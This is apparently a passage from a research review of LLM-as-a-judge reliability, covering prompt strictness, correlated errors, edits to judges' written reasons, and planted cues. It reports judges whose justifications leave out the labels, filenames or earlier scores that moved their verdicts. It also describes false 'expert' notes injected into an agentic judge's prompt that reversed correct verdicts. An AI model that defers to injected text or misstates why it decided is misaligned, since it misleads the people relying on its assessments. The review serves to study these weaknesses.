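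Strictness is easy to change as well. When *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) replaced a strict rubric with a lenient one, 32% to 70.5% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model, nearly all from unsafe to safe. In *SLMJury* (2026), telling judges to be strict lowered the performance of one small model, Phi-4-mini, by almost 12% because it became less confident in correct verdicts, while the best judges' performance hardly changed. A longer, more detailed prompt can have a similar effect without mentioning strictness. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, judges decided whether answers to difficult questions were correct. Wrongly accepted answers made up 81.3% of their errors with a minimal prompt but 52.4% with a detailed one, although overall accuracy stayed close to 96.5%.

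A critical prompt can still be useful for scoring. All outputs receive the same prompts, so a call that is equally harsh on all of them can still rank wrong outputs below correct ones, and removing the critique call made CONSTRUCT noticeably worse at this. But the harshness also makes that call more likely to give the lowest score, and the user then reads its justification without knowing that the judge was told to object.

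Prompts can also reduce unwarranted criticism. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, counted complaints about answers that contained no errors. When they numbered the sentences of the source text and required the judge to cite one for each complaint, the count fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per answer. In a separate experiment, telling the judge which requirements the answer had to meet reduced the count by 3.59 per answer.

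### The case for showing the harshest call

If only one of five calls detects an error, that call probably gave the lowest score. Combining the five justifications into an average would obscure the one that mentions the error. Judge models miss many errors. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models assess feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

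An objection from judges like these is informative because it is rare. Suppose a judge rejects 4% of valid items and 25% of invalid ones, and 7.5% of all items are invalid, as in this dataset. Out of 1,000 items, it would reject about 19 of the 75 invalid ones and 37 of the 925 valid ones. One objection therefore raises the probability that an item is invalid from 7.5% to about 34%. That is a good reason to look at the item, though about two out of three objections would be mistaken.

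Jain and colleagues also tested how many objections should be enough to reject an item. Requiring four objections from the 14 judges gave the best estimates of how much of each model's feedback was valid, with a maximum error of 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for a simple majority. The best threshold was therefore below a majority but higher than a single objection. However, CONSTRUCT's prompts ask judges to be much stricter than these judges were, and an objection should count for less when the judge was told to find fault.

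A reviewer may not need a full explanation of the score. Someone checking a form with 56 fields benefits from a sentence that points to the right one, even if three other calls had different complaints. If the sentence is wrong, the reviewer loses a few seconds, but the lost time grows with the number of outputs. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 automated evaluators at MagicSchool, an education company, where real failures had become so rare that a 1% false-alarm rate overwhelmed the reviewers. The company softened its prompts and tested them against severe cases that should always fail. For critical checks, it used several judges and stopped as soon as one passed the output. An output therefore failed only if every judge rejected it, so any judge's justification for a failure came with the other judges' agreement that the output should fail.

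### What a pipeline could show instead

A pipeline can calculate the final score again without each call in turn. This requires no further model calls, only the intermediate scores:

change in final score = (final score − score from the omitted call) / (number of calls − 1)

Leaving out the lowest score always raises a simple average the most, so this calculation would select the same text as CONSTRUCT's rule, but it would also show how much that call mattered. The interface could show that the first invented set would score 0.86 without this objection, and that the second set's score would hardly change. If the user reviews everything below 0.80, the harsh call in the first set is the only reason the output needs a review.

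When a pipeline combines verdicts by majority vote, the strictest judge may have little influence on the result. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used three judges to check individual assertions and tested the effect of removing each one. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strictest, passing 41.7% of the assertions, compared with 53.6% for GPT-5.4 and 63.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. But GPT-5.4 and Claude agreed on 88.9% of the assertions, and on those Gemini's vote could not change the majority verdict. The strictest judge's justification would therefore often have been the one least relevant to the result.

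Recalculating the score does not show whether the other calls objected to the same fault. The user needs their reasons for that, and CONSTRUCT has already generated them. Four short explanations for one doubtful field would be manageable, but five assessments of a long document would take much longer to read. A model could summarise them, but the summary would also be written after the score and might hide disagreements between the calls. It would also help to label explanations from prompts that required an objection.

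A shorter option is to report how many calls agree, for example that four of five gave a low score and three of those named the date. The two counts can differ because calls can agree that an output is bad without agreeing on why. CONSTRUCT's listing calls already return the names of the fields they suspect, so part of this count needs no interpretation of the text. The user can also judge from the split how cautious to be. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) studied a panel of seven judges that assessed code and found that they wrongly rejected correct code in 33.7% of cases where the vote was close, compared with 7.5% elsewhere.

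Agreement between calls is weaker evidence than it looks, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. According to *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), this dependence is why adding more judges often fails to improve a majority vote. A standard formula converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. By this formula, that happens when the correlation is about 0.44, and five votes with the same correlation count as about 1.8. CONSTRUCT sends all five calls to the same model, which may make their errors more alike, although the different prompts are meant to counteract this. If all five calls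 found the date wrong, that should therefore carry much less weight than if five independent reviewers had.

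## Does the score follow from the reasons written down?

The judge writes its reasons before its score, but the score may not depend on them, even if the judge objects to the same date in all five calls. A researcher can test this by editing the reasons, leaving everything else unchanged, and having the model write the score again.

Suppose a judge model writes that an invoice date is impossible, rates the error 5 out of 5 for severity, and gives the output the lowest score. To test whether the score depends on the severity rating, a researcher can change the 5 to a 1, keep the invoice, output and instructions the same, and let the model continue from the edited rating. If the score does depend on the rating, it should rise.

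### Editing the judge's list of errors

Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, ran this experiment on models judging news summaries and short stories. They followed the format of *OpeNLGauge* (2025), an evaluation method that uses openly available models. For each error, the judge quotes the faulty passage, explains the problem and rates its severity from 1 to 5. It then gives the whole text one of five grades, from "Unacceptable" to "Excellent", which the researchers converted to scores from 1 to 5. The prompt also asks the judge to explain the grade, but the judge writes this explanation after giving the grade, so it cannot affect the score.

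The judges were Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They rated summaries from two datasets, SummEval and QAGS, and stories from a third, HANNA. The researchers edited the lists of errors in five ways:

- They raised or lowered the severity ratings by one or two points.
- They had a language model rewrite the explanations to sound more or less severe.
- They changed the ratings and the wording together.
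- They deleted errors, or added invented ones attached to random passages.
- They added a single error of maximum severity that covered the whole text and, according to its explanation, "completely compromises the quality of this text".

The table shows the percentage of scores that changed after the larger edits. It leaves out texts in which the judge had found no errors.

| Texts | Judge | Ratings +2 | Wording +2 | Both +2 | Both −2 | Two errors deleted | Ruinous error added |
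|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANNA | Nemotron | 22 | 20 | 26 | 93 | 7 | 19 |
| HANNA | Gemma | 49 | 19 | 55 | 65 | 51 | 22 |
| HANNA | Qwen | 57 | 19 | 75 | 83 | 10 | 44 |
| SummEval | Nemotron | 28 | 44 | 61 | 56 | 41 | 66 |
| SummEval | Gemma | 68 | 60 | 79 | 86 | 30 | 71 |
| SummEval | Qwen | 51 | 33 | 68 | 55 | 37 | 50 |
| QAGS | Nemotron | 21 | 29 | 44 | 43 | 36 | 51 |
| QAGS | Gemma | 60 | 23 | 59 | 56 | 80 | 47 |
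| QAGS | Qwen | 28 | 8 | 36 | 54 | 50 | 24 |

With every judge, most stories kept the same score despite the error that supposedly ruined the text, as did 29% to 76% of summaries. When Nemotron changed its score on QAGS, texts that started with a high score did not fall to the lowest score.

Terentowicz and colleagues plotted one case in detail, Nemotron's ratings of factual consistency on SummEval. For texts with two to four listed errors, deleting all but one changed only 32% to 37% of scores. Lowering the severity of every error by two points left 74% of the texts that had scored 4 below 5. In about 10% of the texts with the top score, lowering every severity by one point made the score worse, and lowering the severities by another point restored the score.

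The largest edits made both the ratings and the wording two points more severe, and they changed more than half of the scores in six of the nine combinations. For edits this large, the researchers go too far in concluding that a text would usually not have scored lower if the judge had considered its errors more severe. Whether the judges respond more to wording than to numbers depends on the direction of the edit. Softer wording changed more scores than lowering the ratings by two points in seven of the nine combinations, but harsher wording changed fewer scores than raising the ratings by two points, also in seven. The researchers conclude that the judges respond more to wording, which is true of the case they plot but not of the full results.

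All three models date from 2024, and current judges may base their scores more closely on their own notes. The results show that a judge can write a detailed list of errors and then give a score that depends only loosely on it, but not how often this happens with GPT-4.1-mini, the judge in CONSTRUCT's benchmark, or with newer models.

### What an unmoved score shows

If the score stays the same after someone edits the judge's notes, the judge may have ignored them, or it may have checked them against the text it is rating, which is still in its input. A judge that rereads a good summary should disregard an inserted claim that the summary is worthless. Likewise, deleting an error from the notes doesn't remove it from the summary, so a judge that checks again should keep the score low.

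Rereading is a poor explanation for scores that move the wrong way. Deleting errors from the notes lowered the score in about 1% to 3% of cases, and in up to 18% for some models and criteria. Some of these changes may be random, since a judge can give the same text different scores. Terentowicz and colleagues don't describe a control in which the judge scored a text again from unedited notes. If some scores would have changed anyway, the edits had even less effect than the table suggests.

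The five-point scale works in the opposite direction by hiding small effects. A judge might consider a summary slightly better after an edit and still give it a 4. On CONSTRUCT's 0–100 scale, the same edit might have moved the score from 74 to 78.

The judge may also have overlooked the edit. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) addresses this problem for judges that evaluate claims about images. Its measure compares the effect of an edit that reverses the correct verdict with the effect of a control edit that doesn't. A low result does not prove that the judge disregards the image, because the judge may not have perceived the change. A changed digit in a long list of errors is also easy to miss. For written reasons, a suitable control would be a paraphrase that keeps the severity the same.

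Hiding the output and having the judge score from its notes alone would rule out rereading. If editing the notes still did not change the score, the judge would have to be ignoring or misreading them. However, this would test a slightly different judge, since the one in the pipeline can see the output.

A judge model's written reasons can be accurate even if they don't affect its score. For example, an impossible date in the output might both lower the score and prompt the judge's objection. Editing the objection would then leave the score unchanged, even though the objection names the true cause. In Siegel and colleagues' terms, this editing test measures causal faithfulness, but a user who wants to know why the score is low needs explanatory faithfulness.

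If deleting a written reason changes the score, that doesn't prove the justification is faithful either. Suppose a label naming a cheap model leads the judge to look for faults, and it writes down one it would otherwise have ignored. Deleting that fault may well raise the score. The written reason did affect the score, but the user never learns that the label prompted it.

### Criterion scores and overall verdicts

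Many judges rate an output on several criteria before giving an overall verdict, and their justifications often refer to those ratings. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely the ratings and the verdict agree, without editing anything. It used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests in which a judge compares each model's answer with one from a fixed reference model. The judge rates correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and gives an overall verdict in the same reply.

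Feuer and colleagues call their measure *schematic adherence*. They looked for the weights that best predict the overall verdict from the five criterion scores:

overall = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + remainder

They also tried a more flexible formula with squares and products of the scores. Schematic adherence is the share of the variation in verdicts that the better-fitting formula explains. It would be 100% if a judge always derived its verdict from the criteria in the same way and one of the formulas matched that way.

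The criteria left 26.2% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and 44.6% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Two models that reason before answering did worse, at 51.9% for QwQ-32B and 70.8% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Switching off their reasoning raised the figures to about 60% and 90%. These are old models too, and they differ so much that developers would have to measure their own judge.

Some of the unexplained variation may be legitimate. The judge is instructed to consider how much each criterion matters for the subject at hand, so it may rightly give correctness more weight in mathematics and style more weight in poetry. A formula with one set of weights for all requests cannot fully account for this. The software also added noise by recording "no preference" when it could not extract a verdict.

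Feuer and colleagues also found that most pairs of criteria produced nearly the same ranking, with correlations above 0.93. This weakens a justification that attributes a low score to one criterion. If completeness and style scores nearly always fall together, "the answer is incomplete" may reflect a low overall assessment that the judge could equally have attributed to style.

### Reversing the criterion

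A justification often appeals to a standard, such as a requirement that an answer state a dose. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether verdicts depend on the standard by reversing it. They took 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by clinicians, and had a language model turn each criterion into its opposite. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, assessed the same response under both versions.

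Only 16.8% of the verdicts on responses written by Gemma, and 32.2% of those on responses written by LLaMA, flipped as expected between the two versions of the criterion. The judge failed the response under both versions in 82.4% of the Gemma cases and 64.7% of the LLaMA cases. It passed the response under both in at most 3.1% of cases. So the main problem was the judge's strong tendency to fail responses regardless of the criterion.

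However, a judge can be right to fail a response on both a criterion and its opposite. A response that mentions no dose fails both "gives the correct starting dose" and "gives an incorrect starting dose". Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that the meaning of the criteria had been reversed, but a response can still meet neither version. The flip rates therefore probably overstate the judge's insensitivity. In a companion test that changed the response and kept the criterion, the verdict reversed as expected in 37.7% of 493 pairs and in the wrong direction in another 17.8%.

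The researchers also trained small classifiers to predict the verdict from the criterion alone, without seeing the response. With passes and failures weighted equally, so that guessing would score 50%, the classifiers were right 80% to 88% of the time. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, which would make even a perfect judge's verdicts predictable. The reversal test was meant to rule out this explanation by comparing verdicts on the same response.

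Neither test examines or edits the judge's written reasons. The tests are relevant to justifications because a judge that fails a response under both a criterion and its opposite could cite whichever one it was given as the reason. The judge was a small model, and larger ones may do much better.

### Deleting the sentences a judge cites

If the passages a judge names did influence its score, removing them should change the score. *From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to ratings of how well teachers give feedback. It used transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons, cut into 15-minute segments that experts rated from 1 to 7. Nine language models also rated the segments and, in response to a separate prompt, listed the ten sentences that mattered most. The researchers deleted these sentences one by one and had the same model rate the segment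 again after each deletion.

They compared the lists with SHAP, a standard method for estimating how much each part of an input contributes to a model's result. SHAP doesn't rely on the model's own explanation. It calculates a sentence's contribution from how the score changes when that sentence is added to different combinations of the others. Suppose a segment has two sentences, A and B, and the model gives it 4 with neither, 5 with only A, 4.5 with only B, and 6 with both. Adding A raises the score by 1 when B is absent and by 1.5 when B is present, so A's contribution is the average, 1.25. B's is 0.75, and together they account for the whole rise from 4 to 6. Real transcripts have too many combinations to try them all, so SHAP estimates the averages from a sample.

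Bueno and colleagues used SHAP on eight smaller models they had trained for this task, including versions of BERT. The table shows the average change in score per deleted sentence for six of the 17 models, and the change after deleting random sentences of similar length.

| Model | Source of the sentences | Chosen sentences | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.0329 | 0.0082 |
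| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.0219 | 0.0075 |
| DeBERTaV3 large | SHAP | 0.0049 | −0.0064 |
| Qwen3 235B | The model's own list | 0.0388 | −0.0036 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The model's own list | 0.0174 | −0.0076 |
| Mistral Small | The model's own list | 0.0033 | 0.0016 |

Deleting all ten sentences changes the score by ten times the figure in the table, or about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale for Qwen3 235B and only 0.03 for Mistral Small.

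Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is considerably more faithful than the lists that language models write. The per-sentence averages alone do not support this, because a language model has the largest change and the average over all models is about 0.018 for SHAP and 0.017 for the written lists. But the small models' scores vary much less from one segment to another, so a change of the same size is relatively larger for them.

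Testing each list of sentences on the other kind of model gives stronger evidence. Deleting the sentences that language models had chosen changed the small models' scores much less than deleting SHAP's choices did. But deleting SHAP's top sentence often caused a large, immediate shift in a language model's rating, even though SHAP had calculated its choices from a different model. SHAP's list shared only one or two of ten sentences with the language model's own list, so the language models had often left out sentences that affected their ratings.

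The test may still underestimate the accuracy of the written lists. A segment can contain more than 260 sentences, and if a teacher asks many good questions, deleting a few of them may not change the rating. The test also averages rating changes with their signs, so the rise from deleting a sentence that shows poor feedback cancels out the drop from deleting a good one. An accurate list containing both kinds could therefore average close to zero.

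The ratings were also poor. The best language model's ratings were off from the expert ratings by 1.02 points on average, a larger error than the 0.96 from giving every segment the same middle rating. The lists came from a separate request, so they are more like an explanation produced after scoring than like the text from one of CONSTRUCT's calls.

### Judging without reasons

Removing the written reasons is a cruder test than editing them, because it also removes the extra computation that comes with writing. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* compared judges with and without explanations, using 13 models that chose between pairs of answers. Among other things, it measured the share of pairs for which the verdict changed when the two answers swapped places.

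When the answers differed clearly in quality, ten of the 13 judges became less consistent without reasons. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of unstable pairs rose from 22% to 36%. When the answers were close in quality, seven judges became less consistent and six became more consistent. DeepSeek-V3 improved the most, with its share of unstable pairs falling from 47% to 35%.

The researchers attribute the mixed result to differences in ability, but some results don't fit that explanation. When GPT-4o-mini gave reasons, it was inconsistent on 50% of the close pairs, the second-highest rate among the judges. Without reasons, its rate fell to 42%. For some judges, writing an explanation apparently introduces arguments that depend on the order of the answers.

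In another experiment, the judge first wrote criteria for each question, then used them for every pair of answers to that question. This reduced the share of unstable pairs by 16.1%. The written criteria must have influenced the verdicts, at least by making the judge apply a similar standard each time, but greater consistency does not necessarily make the judge's justifications more faithful.

### Computing the score from the list

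A pipeline can ensure that the score follows from the judge's list of errors by calculating the score from that list. TIGERScore, an evaluation model from Jiang and colleagues (2023), lists errors with a penalty for each, and the final score is the sum of the penalties. If an output has a wrong date with a penalty of −4 and a wrong currency with a penalty of −1, the score is −5. A reader can see that the date error accounts for four fifths of the score and that deleting it from the list would raise the score to −1.

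Terentowicz and colleagues call this design fully faithful with respect to the final score, because no model predicts that score. They also say it agrees less well with human ratings. One likely reason is that the penalties are added up without any judgment about the total. If the model lists the same error twice, the penalty doubles, and an error it fails to list does not lower the score, even if the text is plainly bad.

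The list can also be wrong even when the score follows from it. If the date was actually right, the score is still −5 and still matches the explanation. According to *OpeNLGauge*, TIGERScore is one of several evaluation models whose developers used proprietary models such as GPT-4 to generate, filter or annotate the training data. Mistakes in that data could carry over into TIGERScore's lists. The sum also does not explain why the model chose a penalty of 4. A label saying that a cheap model wrote the output could have raised the penalty from 2, and the list would not show it.

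*Faithful or Fabricated?* proposes a compromise called Proof-Before-Preference, for judges that compare two summaries. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, quoting the source text. It then has to score each criterion from those notes alone, and it cannot change them. A weighted sum of the scores determines the ranking, so the unexplained variation that Feuer and colleagues measured cannot arise in that step. But a model still turns the notes into scores, so the scores may not follow from the notes.

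In the fault list and evidence calls, CONSTRUCT calculates a field's score from whether the judge lists it as suspect. The reason written beside the field has no effect, so a field listed for a nonsensical reason gets the same low score as one listed for a good reason. Both calls take the document score from a number the judge writes after the list, and no calculation forces that number to be low when a field is suspect.

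## Do judges mention the things that moved their verdicts?

A judge that lowers its score because of a label naming a cheap model can leave the label out of its justification. Editing the written reasons will not reveal the omission, since the label is not among them. To find such omissions, researchers add a cue to the judge's prompt, a detail unrelated to quality, and then change only that cue. If the verdict changes by more than chance would explain, the cue affected it, and the researchers can check whether the justification mentions it.

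### Labels that judges rarely mention

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two texts and give a brief reason. The texts were 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. The prompt labeled each text with an invented sentence, for example that story 1 dated from 1950 and story 2 from 2025. The judge then saw the same pair with the labels swapped. Other labels gave the source of the text (an expert, a human, a language model or unknown) or the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education.

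The researchers report two rates:

- The *verdict shift rate* measures how much swapping the labels changes the verdicts.
- The *cue acknowledgement rate* is the share of justifications that explicitly refer to the label.

The paper defines the shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip, but its tables report a net difference:

shift = % choosing text 1 when it has label A − % choosing text 1 when it has label B

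Suppose that when the date labels are swapped, 40 of 100 verdicts change to follow the newer date and 10 change to follow the older one. The net shift is 30 points, although 50 verdicts changed. So the share of flipped verdicts is at least as large as the published figure. The acknowledgement rate covers all justifications, including those for verdicts that stayed the same.

| Texts | Label | Judge | Shift (points) | Justifications mentioning the label |
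|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | Date | Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% |
| LitBench | Education | Qwen3 235B | 74 | 13% |
| LitBench | Education | Claude 3 Haiku | 65 | 1.5% |
| LitBench | Human or language model | Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 1.5% |
| ELI5 | Date | GPT-4o | 30 | 0% |
| ELI5 | Date | Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% |
| ELI5 | Date | Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% |
| ELI5 | Ethnicity | Qwen3 235B | −3 | 46% |

Swapping the dates changed at least 71 of Claude 3 Haiku's 100 choices between stories, but none of its justifications mentioned a date. Qwen3 often mentioned dates on ELI5, but the published rates do not show whether it did so when the dates had changed its verdict. Across all labels, about 10% of the justifications for ELI5 and 2% of those for LitBench mentioned a label. Gemma and Qwen3 wrote nearly all of the ELI5 justifications that did so. Gender labels had little effect on any judge, and no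 justification mentioned them.

A date can be a fair reason to prefer one factual answer over another, since a 1950 explanation of genetics is probably out of date, and the judges could not know that the labels were false. It is a much weaker reason to prefer one story over another. The output format also made the judges less likely to mention the date, because they wrote their choice first and then had to explain why the chosen text was better. This encourages praise of the text even if the date made the difference.

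*The Silent Judge*, an earlier workshop version by Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani (2025), used only the source and date labels and reported the same pattern for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Noticing a cue and using it

On ELI5, 46% of Qwen3's justifications mentioned the authors' ethnicity, yet swapping the ethnicity labels had almost no net effect on its verdicts. A mention alone therefore does not prove that a label influenced the verdict.

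Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, found the same thing with newer judges. They had judges compare pairs of answers with the same content, one of which also displayed citations and source titles. On questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, GPT-5.5 preferred the cited answer in 85.8% of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%. Every justification for preferring the cited answer contained words about sources or citations, but so did 96.5% of GPT-5.5's justifications for ties, 40.1% of Claude's and 15.6% of DeepSeek's.

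These judges often called the cited answer better supported or easier to verify, and the citations do seem to have caused their verdicts. An answer with source titles but without the full evidence display still won 58.8% of GPT-5.5's comparisons, while an answer with only extra padding almost always lost. The justifications were therefore nearly faithful, but they were incorrect because the citations added no new evidence.

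Judges may mention citations more readily than dates or authors because citations sound like a respectable reason. This would also fit the higher acknowledgement rates on factual questions, where a recent date or an educated author seems relevant. But Qwen3's frequent mentions of ethnicity don't fit this explanation, and neither study tested it.

### Do newer judges still respond to labels?

Marioriyad and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested three much newer ones, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, on four documents he had written himself. He asked them to score the quality of the writing from 0 to 10 and changed only the filename, which named a person, a language model or nobody. Each judge scored every combination of document and filename 152 times.

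The average effects were small, mostly 0.1 to 0.2 points, but they were larger for individual documents. Claude scored a text about junior chess in Wales 0.77 points higher when the filename named a rival company's model than when it named nobody. It scored a sample exam answer 0.75 points higher under its own name than under a rival's, but scored a book extract lower under its own name. Such effects can cancel out, so an average near zero doesn't mean that a judge ignores filenames. Popov asked only for scores, so his results show that labels still affect them, but not whether a justification would have mentioned the labels.

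Cues can also sway judges that gather their own evidence. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), judges could run code, query databases and inspect files to check whether an AI agent had completed a task. The researchers then added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the model and the task. On four of the five datasets, notes claiming failure misled judges more than notes claiming success, so this kind of cue is especially relevant to low scores.

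In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, the judge reached the right conclusion in its own words and then deferred to the expert's note. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived, then failed the work anyway. Unlike a filename, an expert's opinion could reasonably carry some weight with a judge, but even a note whose author admitted to only skimming the work led judges to reverse about one in ten correct verdicts.

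A cue can also add faults to the judge's list. Brown and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark which kinds of error a failed attempt contained. When a note asserted that a kind of error was present, the judge marked more kinds than without the note. A note that only asked it to check had much less effect. A user who sees the list could easily assume the judge found every item on its own.

### Earlier scores left in the prompt

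Pipelines sometimes send an output back for revision and include its old score when they ask the judge to assess it again. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) tests whether the old score affects the new one. Eight judges scored 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the researchers told the judges in the prompt that the answer was a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. They chose that score at random from below the pass mark, so it contained no information about the answer.

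Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by an average of 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's showed no clear change. The share of answers that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude as the judge and by 14 with GPT-4.1.

For one creative-writing answer, GPT-4.1 gave a score of 5 a probability of about 93% and a 4 about 7% when the prompt didn't include the revision information. With that information, the probability of a 4 rose to nearly 100%, and it was almost the same whether the previous score was 1.0 or 3.9. The presence of the revision information seems to have mattered more than the value of the previous score. Since the prompt also added the attempt number, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the previous score.

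Earlier verdicts had a similar effect on real data. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 messages that another model had misclassified in a compliance check. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the errors when it judged the messages afresh, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the wrong label. In a related test on messages that the other model had classified correctly, telling the judge to disregard such information prevented a loss of accuracy. The instruction did not help in a test with numerical scores, where asking for step-by-step analysis made the drop larger.

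The judges in the scoring experiment also wrote rationales, but Kapetanovic and colleagues did not report whether these mentioned the previous score. A rationale that discussed only the answer would have left out a factor that lowered the score by up to 0.7 points on average. CONSTRUCT's five parallel calls do not receive one another's scores, but a developer could still include an old score in all five prompts.

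### When neither text deserves to win

A cue test is easier to interpret when the two texts are equally good, because any consistent preference must then come from something else. Most of the tests in *Faithful or Fabricated?* used two summaries of a document by the same language model. Two people who each checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. Five small judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared the summaries under five conditions:

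- **Blind:** The judge saw no labels.
- **Truth:** Labels named a language model as the source of one summary and an older extraction program as the source of the other.
- **Flip:** The researchers exchanged the labels.
- **Placebo:** The summaries carried credible-looking badges that contained no information.
- **Reveal-After:** The judge decided with the flipped labels, then saw the original ones and could revise its verdict.

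The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge preferred summary 1 when given an ordinary prompt. No judge declared a tie with this prompt.

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

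Adding labels turned a nearly even split into a strong preference. If the judges had been following the content of the labels, swapping them should have reversed that preference, but all five judges still favoured summary 1. The presence of labels affected the verdicts, but these results do not show that the judges simply preferred summaries credited to a language model.

The researchers also compared the explanations a judge wrote with and without labels when its verdict stayed the same. They report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1 and conclude that the judges substantially rewrote their explanations. The figure is hard to take at face value because, by the paper's formula, it means that the two explanations had strongly opposed numerical representations, which would be surprising for two texts defending the same choice between the same summaries. The study also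 measured whether the explanations' wording resembled descriptions of the favoured label. This resemblance was fairly common for Mistral and Llama and rare for the other three judges, but the study did not count how often the explanations mentioned the labels.

Proof-Before-Preference, which locks the evidence before the judge gives any scores, made the verdicts far more stable. The judges declared ties in 82% to 94% of blind comparisons, and adding labels changed the number of ties by at most 14 in 1,000. In the Reveal-After condition, the judges revised 5% to 22% of their verdicts, compared with 76% to 85% under the ordinary prompt. They may have made some of those revisions only because they had to decide again.

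Locking the evidence seems to matter more than giving the judge a list of criteria. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, 30–55% of explanations under the ordinary prompt used wording that matched the padding, for instance by treating length as detail. Asking the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency raised the range to 48–70%, while Proof-Before-Preference, which locks the evidence, lowered it to 15–26%.

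However, a judge that always declared a tie would also appear unaffected by labels. Zhao and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on pairs in which one answer left out a necessary step of reasoning. It chose the better answer every time under an ordinary prompt, but in only 11% of comparisons under a strict prompt that required a tie whenever both final answers were correct. A two-step method that removed the citations but kept the reasoning restored this to 100%, although it cost five to six times as much as a single call. Proof-Before-Preference would need a similar test on summaries that differ moderately in quality.

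*Faithful or Fabricated?* acknowledges that it covers only summaries, gives no confidence intervals and does not repeat its experiments with different random seeds. It adds that its measures of explanations may depend on the software that scores them. The researchers consider insensitivity to cues necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

### Testing the details that were already there

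Planted labels reveal only the influences that a researcher thought to plant. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) instead tested details already present in the question. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and when the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it chose the candidate now described as a woman 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited traits, skills and age but never gender.

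The general method has four steps:

1. A second model lists the concepts in a question, such as each candidate's age, gender and skills.
2. It writes new versions of the question that change or remove one concept at a time.
3. The researchers measure how much each change alters the distribution of the first model's answers. This is the concept's *effect*.
4. They count how often the explanations imply that the concept influenced the answer. This is its *mention rate*.

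The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the two sets of numbers:

faithfulness = correlation(effects, mention rates)

A score of 1 means mention rates rise in step with effects, and a negative score means the explanations tend to emphasise the wrong concepts. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this could not be determined.

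| Concept | Effect on GPT-4o's answers | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% |

The correlation between these columns is −0.5. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because their statistical model also draws on the other questions. GPT-4o's explanations described the men's actions as ambiguous, but when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man asking for help. The researchers suggest that safety training had made the model avoid judging people by social group, which the explanations did not mention.

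Average scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 on questions about social bias and from 0.30 to 0.50 on medical questions. GPT-3.5 scored highest on both, ahead of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each set had only 30 questions, and the uncertainty ranges were wide and overlapped.

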